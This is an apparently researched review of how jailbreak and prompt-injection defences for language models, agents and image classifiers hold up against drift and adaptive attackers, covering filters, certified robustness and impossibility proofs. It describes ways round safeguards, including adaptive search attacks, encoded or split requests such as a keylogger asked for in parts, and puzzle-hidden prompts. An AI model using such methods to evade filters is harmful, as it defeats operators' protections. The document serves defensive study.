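After the first month, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector without human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it as if all those labels were correct. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones, and each round of training prepared it for the next small change. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt did no better.

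Self-training needed enough human labels at the start. With only one week of labels, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was never updated. Weekly human labels kept misses at 0.2% even from the same start. Piet and colleagues tried to save computing power by retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about, but this also removed the benefit of self-training, even with a full month of initial labels.

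A detector that learns from its own judgements can't learn from attacks that it doesn't recognise, so Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for unfamiliar ones. It uses the fact that a reusable jailbreak should work with many different harmful requests:

1. If the language model gives an answer that looks harmful, the monitor examines the prompt.
2. Another language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the text.
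3. The monitor combines the remaining text with ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, and sends them to a small language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, and 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector did better on this data but much worse on two automated attacks that the data did not include. The monitor caught 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to show new kinds of attack to human analysts, who could add examples to the detector's training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes another kind of alarm, for changes in the overall mix of incoming attacks.

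Novelty seems to matter more than age, both here and for network intrusion detectors. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), three such detectors trained on earlier attacks caught 96% to 99.8% of later attacks from the same families in the same recordings. When the researchers left a family out of training, the detectors caught on average only 18% to 70% of its attacks.

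### Decay without an opponent

The jailbreak filter that was never updated got much worse over the nine months, but in the last month it still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks while blocking only one harmless request in a thousand. A developer who released it and never updated it would have been far better off than one with no filter. Whether a 5.5% miss rate is good enough depends on how much damage one miss can do and how many attempts attackers can make.

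However, Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not design their jailbreaks to get past it. The jailbreaks from 2023 changed partly because AI companies were training their chatbots to resist the old ones, but their writers could not have been adapting to a filter that researchers built afterwards. If the filter had been in use, JailbreakChat users would presumably have voted for the templates that got past it, and its rare misses could have become the most popular jailbreaks. The study measures drift and is weak evidence about attackers who study the defence. It also covers only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message, and most of its data come from just 76 templates.

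Dalvi and colleagues warned that methods for handling drift don't solve the adversarial problem, because they allow the data to change but not to change in response to the filter. Recent evidence from malware detection supports this. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that existing methods that helped detectors keep up with three years of drift did little against deliberate evasion, and vice versa. Retraining on newly labelled apps gave the best scores on ordinary later apps, but an attacker with access to the model still succeeded 98.2% of the time. An attacker who knows that a detector trains on its own labels could also try to corrupt those labels.

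### Why not just block more?

An operator could respond to decay by lowering the filter's threshold, which catches more attacks without retraining. In the last month of the jailbreak data, raising the allowed false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% cut the fixed detector's miss rate from 5.5% to 2.5%.

But harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreaks a day. Lowering the threshold would catch 30 more jailbreaks a day, but it would also raise the number of harmless requests blocked from 1,000 to 10,000, or 300 more for each extra jailbreak caught. The harmless share of all blocked requests would rise from about half to more than nine in ten.

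Sending blocked items to human reviewers doesn't help much if there are too many to review. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review about 80 a day. If 9,000 of those apps were harmless, a 1% false positive rate would produce 90 false alarms a day, which alone would exceed the reviewers' capacity.

Thresholds can go stale too. In the study of network intrusions, thresholds set to give a false positive rate of 1% on earlier traffic gave 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic. The error can be much larger when the developer sets the threshold on unrealistic data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to identify jailbreaks. With its threshold set to block 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions, one detector blocked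 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back close to the target, but the detectors then missed more attacks. With a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve kinds of published jailbreak, even though the attackers did not try to adapt. A small error in the threshold can also greatly change how often a detector catches a particular kind of attack. For one kind, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

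## Does a fixed defence survive an attacker who adapts to it?

The jailbreak filter that Piet and colleagues never updated held up fairly well, but nobody had been trying to get past it. Other researchers have tested fixed defences against attackers who were trying, first on image classifiers and later on language models and agents. Nearly all of those defences failed. A few greatly reduced the attackers' success, though mostly in tests that their own designers ran.

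### The record on image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors meant to tell altered images from natural ones. They considered attackers who don't know that a detector exists, attackers who know its design but don't have a copy, and attackers who have full knowledge of it. Against attackers with full knowledge, five of the detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who knew nothing about them.

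Two of the detectors were trained on a stored set of altered images. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of new alterations by an attacker who didn't know about the detectors. An attacker who set out to fool the detector and the classifier together succeeded every time, and altered the images only 10% to 13% more on average. On small colour photographs, these detectors performed poorly even against the unaware attacker, catching 70% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 40%.

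Later reviews had similar results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on making it hard to calculate which pixel changes would help an attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined, although their designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

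One method came through this period fairly well. Madry and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on attacked images, as others had, but they made new attacks throughout the training. With a stored set, the developer computes one altered image x_old for each training image, using an earlier model, and then trains the new model M to minimise

average of ℓ(M(x_old), y),

where ℓ is the loss and y the right answer. With regenerated attacks, the developer instead minimises

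average of [ the largest ℓ(M(x′), y) over all x′ in T(x) ],

where T(x) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may use. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. The training program therefore searches for a damaging alteration in a few steps, adjusts the model to withstand it, and searches again using the adjusted model.

A model can do well on a stored set of attack images by learning the quirks of those images. An attacker who starts afresh against the trained model will produce images without those quirks, so the training helps little. If the training program keeps regenerating the attacks, the quirks keep changing, and the model has to become harder to fool in general. The result is still a one-time defence, but the model has already faced an adaptive attacker thousands of times during training. Nasr and colleagues consider this the only kind of training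 on attacks that has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. On a standard set of small colour photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by about 3% of its range, Athalye and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47% for Madry's classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Without an attack, the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all of these photographs right. An attacker could therefore still get a wrong answer on about one image in four, even within a pixel limit that real attackers have no reason to follow. The benchmark cited by Dai and colleagues shows that other kinds of alteration can reduce accuracy far more.

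### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing their defences against stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought that the field had forgotten what it learned from images. In October 2025 they published tests of twelve defences against much stronger attackers. The defences were of four kinds:

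- **Changes to the prompt.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers is aimed mainly at jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign at prompt injection.
- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe.
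- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel gives a model a secret test task to see whether the input distracts it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs.

The attacks all followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write better candidates. What differed was who or what did the proposing:

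- A *gradient* attack uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help.
- A *reinforcement learning* attack trains another language model to write attacks and rewards it for progress. For each target it had 32 sessions of five attempts.
- A *search* attack keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the best of them, with up to 800 queries per target.
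- In the *human* attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with only the attacks they thought most likely to work against it. They checked the successes by hand because automatic scoring can be fooled too.

Most of the twelve defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks, such as sending Slack messages or booking trips, while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The search attack raised that rate to 96%.

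The table gives more of the AgentDojo results for two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack uses the benchmark's stock wording. The fixed-attack and search columns give the share of scenarios in which the attacker got the model to carry out the planted task. The median number of queries excludes scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini: fixed attack | Gemini: search | Gemini: median queries | Gemini: user's tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
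|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so even a worthless filter would have received a perfect score. The search attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios on the undefended model. A static test can therefore fail to distinguish a good defence from none and make an undefended model look safe.

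PIGuard did best of the filters on Gemini, limiting the search's success rate to 71%, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' modest resistance would survive tuning to a tolerable false positive rate. They also conclude that the prompting defences add nothing, which looks right for Gemini, but Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, where the search's success rate fell from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the search had only one run at each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

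As a group, people did better than the search program. On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the humans because it sets many people against one run of the program. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

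The failure of the trained defences is consistent with the results for image models. The designers trained their models on attacks generated by rules of thumb and optimisation, and new attacks got through. Regenerating attacks throughout training is the obvious remedy, but it is much harder with text, because changing a word can have a large and unpredictable effect, while changing a pixel slightly has a small and fairly predictable one. GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some AI developers now train against their own automated attackers, which is closer to what worked for images.

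### How strong were these attackers?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not ask what an attack would cost. This follows the custom in cryptography of assuming a capable opponent. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but they don't count one that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day.

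Many operators care how much effort an attack takes, because a defence that makes each attack take a day could be enough to protect something of little value. The defences tested on AgentDojo demanded far less effort than that. Across all the models and defences tested, the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries. PIGuard raised the median for Gemini from 13 to 46, which would hardly deter anyone who can automate the queries.

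The attackers were less limited in what they could see of the system than in their budget. The search program received each filter's confidence score, and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Someone who plants text on a web page for an agent to read may learn nothing from a failed attack. If the agent and the defence are on sale, however, that attacker could still practise on a private copy, just as Goodfellow's intruder can test his glasses at home.

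Keeping the defence secret gave limited protection. The human participants weren't told which model they faced or that a defence might be present, and they still broke every challenge. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run, yet in one test the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

Some of the defences look better when measured by the share of attempts that succeed. In the competition, 11.1% of the texts that people submitted against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence, compared with 0.4% with MELON. But even at 0.4%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. These comparisons are also noisy. For five of six models, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the PromptGuard filter than without it, presumably because different people attacked or because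 some had learned from earlier rounds.

Nasr and colleagues generally tested each of the twelve defences on its designer's own benchmark, so the success rates can't be used to rank them. They also left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Their evidence therefore covers defences that try to stop the model from being misled, not containment.

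They also don't advise operators to discard their filters, which are easy to install and can stop unskilled or opportunistic attackers. A filter's value depends on who is attacking. An operator who mainly faces people copying jailbreaks from forums can benefit a lot from a filter that a determined expert could beat in an afternoon.

### Jailbreak detectors and web agents in 2026

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later repeated the exercise on four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activity. They set each detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts and gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. The detectors caught between 38% and 83% of jailbreaks from an ordinary automated attack, but only between 0% and 28% when the attack also targeted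 the detector.

A jailbreak that escapes the detector is harmless if the model refuses anyway, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also calculated how often both protections failed:

share of attacks that get a harmful answer × (1 − share that the detector catches).

This averaged 60% on one model and 88% on the other. Both models are small, old and easy to jailbreak, so attacks on a current model would probably get harmful answers less often. The collapse in detection is more informative, although it too comes from attackers with complete access, which users of a commercial service don't have.

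*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse websites. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each test page showed a harmless-looking pop-up that led to something harmful. The attack succeeded if the agent typed into a fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested a malicious file before the defence intervened. In the adaptive version, a language model with a description of the defence, but no access to its internal parameters, revised the page over at most ten rounds.

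Only three defences had much effect on the fixed pages. SnapGuard looks for signs of injection in the screenshot, DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, and ICD gives the agent worked examples of cautious reasoning.

| Defence | Screenshot only: fixed pages | Screenshot only: adapted pages | With page elements: fixed pages | With page elements: adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
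| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| ICD | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Ten rounds of tuning removed most of the benefit of SnapGuard, which had looked by far the best defence. DeAction lost less of its benefit when the agent had the list of page elements, but in that setting it also interrupted 43 of 60 runs on pages with no attack. Pages tuned against one model usually worked on two others behind the same defence, with average success rates of 84% to 95%, so an attacker can tune a page on one agent and use it on another.

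All these agents ran on fairly small models, and the tests used mock websites. A stronger model might refuse more of the pop-ups without a defence, as GPT-5 Mini did with the fixed attack on AgentDojo. The figures measure how much the defences help a weak agent, not how likely an attacker is to hijack a leading commercial one.

### Does the attacker need to adapt at all?

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that saw only screenshots and against the others. But the average success rates for the fixed pages, calculated from their results, were already 78% and 81% respectively. Most of the defences failed before attackers adapted to them. Several had cut success to nearly zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups, unlike these, stated their harmful purpose openly.

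Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found something similar with jailbreaks. They collected 100 from public sources and sent them unaltered to six models that people can download and run. Without a defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. When they added one of five defences that process the prompt, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%, depending on the defence. A sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks that were spread over several messages.

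The designers of these defences mostly had machine-written attacks in mind, which often contain strange strings of characters and stop working if a few characters change. Jailbreaks written by people read like ordinary prose, and the mathematical guarantees that come with some of the defences don't cover them. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. For example, one defence raised the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence, so the choice of model again mattered more than the choice of defence.

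In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested new attacks separately from adaptive ones. They attacked two defences for agents in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage used a standard AgentDojo attack, the second used seven new templates written in advance, and the third used a language model that had information about the defence and revised its attack over ten rounds.

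| Defence | Standard attack | Added by new templates | Added by adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find planted instructions and delete them. Nearly all its failures came from attack templates that nobody had tuned to it. The Sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite everything the agent's tools return, leaving out anything suspicious. Adaptation accounted for more than half of the successful attacks against it. These shares depend on the order of the stages, because an adaptive attacker who went first would have found many of the same weaknesses as the templates.

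A developer who relies on a stored collection is therefore assuming that new attacks will resemble the old ones and that attackers will not learn from this particular defence. A larger and more varied collection makes the first assumption more likely to hold, and it takes so few resources that there is little excuse for not using one, but it does not make the second assumption any safer.

Stored tests can also exaggerate the danger. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate against an undefended agent fell from about 70% to 9%.

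### The defences that held up best

The Sanitizer is one of the better candidates for a fixed defence that partly works. It stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo and limited the three-stage attack to a 30% success rate, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83% to 74%. But its designers chose the attacks, and the adaptive stage had only ten rounds. The search by Nasr and colleagues could use 800 queries, and against GPT-5 Mini it typically needed more than 30 queries to succeed. A ten-round test would have missed many of those successes, so the 30% is best treated as a minimum.

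Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report better figures for MTK, their own jailbreak detector. MTK keeps a reference collection of harmless and harmful prompts. At each layer of the language model, it ranks all the references by closeness to the new prompt and records where the nearest harmless ones fall in the ranking. Harmless prompts tend to stay near harmless references from layer to layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful ones and drift towards harmless ones. MTK learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts and flags departures from it. Against the strongest attack its designers devised, it caught 76% of jailbreaks on one model and 85% on the other. On those models, 17% and 13% of attacks both escaped MTK and got a harmful answer, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for the older detectors.

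This is a large difference, and MTK's designers made a serious attempt to break it. But their attack had to use an approximation, because a ranking changes in jumps and an attacker can't calculate directly which small changes would improve a prompt. Many of the image defences broken in 2018 had looked strong for much the same reason. Search programs and human attackers don't need such calculations, and until someone tests MTK against them, its resistance is promising but unproven.

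Even if the figures hold, 13% to 17% would be too high for a model whose answers could help someone do irreversible harm. That rate might be acceptable for a service that can ban users after a few detected attempts, because MTK would catch most attempts and the attacker would keep losing accounts.

None of the other defences comes as close to surviving an adaptive attacker. In the web agent tests, adaptive attackers' lowest success rates were 69.8% against ICD and 74.1% against DeAction. Their rate against PIGuard on Gemini was 71%, but the agent lost almost half of its usefulness. The most complete protection came from changing the defence. Zhang and colleagues retrained a web agent detector called WARD on their attack pages, and the attackers' success fell from about 90% to zero. However, the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from about 1%. The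 comparison also used a fixed set of attack pages, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the retrained detector.

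## Can a fixed defence be proved to hold?

A proof that a defence holds covers every attacker who stays within the proof's assumptions, while a test covers only the attackers who took part. Raghunathan and colleagues gave such a proof for their small digit-reading network, but methods that analyse a network's internal calculations were hard to scale to networks large enough for ordinary photographs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided this problem with a proof that requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

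### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g adds noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise changes every number in the image by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against, so it tends to mask them. Developers train f on noisy images because otherwise f would label the noisy copies badly.

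Certifying the label of one image takes four steps:

1. The program labels 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its guess.
2. It labels 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count, it calculates a cautious lower limit, p, on the probability that f gives a noisy copy this label. The limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, it certifies the label out to a distance R. Otherwise it gives no answer.

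With two possible labels, the distance is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same formula works with more than two labels if the program treats all the others as a single alternative. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, 99% of such numbers are below about 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, and an attacker who moves the image by less than that cannot change g's label.

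The formula comes from imagining the worst classifier that would fit the evidence. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that gives the certified label to a share p of the old cloud and to as little as possible of the new one. It turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with all its other labels on the far side. It gives the certified label to a noisy copy of the moved image with probability

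Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, this is 99% when d is 0, about 91% when d is 0.5, and 50% when d reaches 1.16, so the majority cannot change before that point. Nobody can derive a larger distance from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its label just beyond R.

A certified distance can be too small to cover some changes that people cannot see. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 1/255 moves the image by √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. A person would not see the difference, but the move exceeds the certified distance of 1.16, so the guarantee does not cover it.

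The classifier may still give the brighter image the certified label. The worst possible classifier would give that label to only 24% of the brighter image's noisy copies, but a real network is unlikely to be that bad, and such a slight brightening probably makes little difference to it. If p were 99.9%, R would be about 1.55 and the guarantee would cover this change, but not a brightening by two levels. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, R could not exceed about 1.9 at this level of noise.

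More noise gives a larger R for the same p but makes images harder to recognise. The table gives 2019 results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the best noise level for each distance.

| Distance | Correct and certified to this distance | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, while labelling it with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The faster procedure gives no label when the vote is close. An attacker within the certified distance can't change the label, but can sometimes make the vote close enough that the image gets none. The guarantee is also only that the label will stay the same, so if f misreads most of the noisy copies, the certified label is wrong.

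### Attacks outside the proof

A certificate of this kind never expires, but it covers only changes that are small by its chosen measure of distance. An attacker can easily exceed that distance by tilting the picture, shifting its colours or adding a sticker, while leaving the picture recognisable. To cover more changes, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) seeks certificates for three measures of distance at once, and checks how well they carry over to rotations, brightness changes and patches. But nobody has an exact description of all the changes that leave a picture recognisable.

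Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, measured how much this matters for defences that rely on training. They tested 16 defended models on small colour photographs against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and elastic distortions, each at 20 strengths. None of the models had met all of these attacks in training. For each attack, the score was

100 × (accuracy of the defence) / (accuracy of a model trained specifically against that attack).

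The best average score was about 68, but the best score against the worst attack was 3.3. Dai and colleagues later called this figure 3.3% robustness in a position paper, but it is a ratio, and the accuracy must have been lower because even the specially trained models make mistakes. Against its worst attack, every model was less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten labels. Taking the worst of 180 results is a harsh test, but an attacker can also choose which attack to use.

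Further experiments tested the usual ways of improving a model. Extra training data raised the average score but left the worst score about the same, and longer training raised the average but lowered the worst.

No later result has clearly replaced this one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still relies on the 2023 benchmark when it ranks worst-case robustness to many kinds of attack as the field's most significant gap. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report progress on a smaller problem in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They penalised a model during training if an attack could greatly change its raw scores for the possible labels. This improved accuracy against the worst of three kinds of attack by 5.48% compared with the same training without the penalty. However, they retrained the model as each new kind of attack became known,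 so the result shows progress for updated defences, not fixed ones.

### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images and refusing to label them does less to avoid these difficulties than many researchers had hoped.

Suppose that a detector is reliable for a certain image up to a distance ε. It accepts the original and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that always gives an answer and is reliable up to ε/2:

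1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

An attacker who moves the original image by at most ε/2 can't defeat this search. It always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and therefore at most ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label.

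The argument works only with a true measure of distance, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for a sticker, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition. The search would also take far too long with a large network, so a fast, reliable detector could exist even if nobody could build a fast, reliable classifier.

Tramèr thinks unlimited computing time would probably not help much, because classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. They can already label every attacked image in their training set correctly, but they do much worse on new ones. He therefore uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, one detector's reported 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9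 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only on static attacks.

The proven results for certified detectors closely match the theorem. One certified classifier was 39% accurate when attackers could change each input value by up to 4/255, and a certified detector was 37% accurate at 8/255. Letting the system refuse inputs thus roughly doubled the distance the certificate could cover. This is useful, but it doesn't help against attacks that this distance doesn't measure.

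### Can a filter judge what a text means?

Developers of language models usually want to forbid certain meanings, and measuring the distance between texts does little to help them do so. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can judge meaning reliably.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs, because language models can write them and a filter may have to decide whether a program would do something forbidden. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide this correctly for every possible program. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. Even for idealised machines, it rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A filter could still stop every harmful program by allowing only those it could verify as safe, though it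 would also block many harmless ones.

Their next argument is that users can disguise forbidden text. For example, a user can ask for an answer with every letter moved three places along the alphabet, then decode it. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the user can reverse it but the filter has no information about which one the user chose. If a text is forbidden, its coded version should be forbidden too, because the user can recover the original. But for any forbidden text and any permitted one, some transformation turns the first into the second. Any permitted answer could therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing.

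This is less damaging for an operator who can tolerate some errors. The proof treats a text as forbidden if it could be a disguise, however unlikely that is. A user who wants a soup recipe to stand for one particular forbidden text would normally have to know that text already. Users who don't know it need a general-purpose code, which often produces gibberish that a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that their proof does not apply to filters that examine the user's request together with the answer. However, the assumption about the model becomes more realistic as models improve. Models in 2023 often made mistakes with such transformations, but a model that can run code can carry them out exactly.

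Users can also split up a request instead of disguising it. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, a user asks for an email inviting someone to download a file, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that emails a file to someone. Each could have an honest use, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has little basis for blocking any of them.

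This trick works only if the user knows how the parts fit together, which limits how much the model adds. In the extreme case, a user can get a model to produce any forbidden text one letter at a time, but the user learns nothing because they must already know the text to ask for the right letters.

The proofs by Glukhov and colleagues do not rule out every defence. An operator can restrict the model to a list of approved inputs and outputs and check the possible combinations in advance, although this makes the model little more than a lookup table. Operators can also monitor users and, as in containment, control which tools and data untrusted text can affect. The proofs do not cover detectors that read the model's internal activity, but Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily guarantee that these work either.

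### Filters that are weaker than the model

Operators want to spend little on a filter, so it usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no prompt filter with so much less computing power can work.

They assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a long chain of calculations. Using more computers at once doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle in their proof is to start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is

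r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. As a toy example, take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10. This remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone to work out from n, and t is so large that the shortcut saves an enormous amount of time.

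The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the answer as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that generates text normally uses random numbers to choose among possible next words, and the attacker uses the hidden data in place of those numbers.
3. The filter can't tell this prompt from a harmless one without solving the puzzle, and it doesn't have time to do so.
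4. The language model recovers the hidden data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The proof uses a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to do all of step 4. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, and they do not show that any commercial model behaves this way. An attacker could write the puzzle openly and ask an ordinary model to solve it, but a filter could then block any prompt that contains such a puzzle. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million in cryptocurrency from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason not to rely solely on a filter that uses little compute. Their theorem shows that no such filter works for every model, but it leaves open whether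 one could work for the models people use.

They prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Here they assume that the harm is very hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so this result matters less for an answer that openly explains how to make a bomb.

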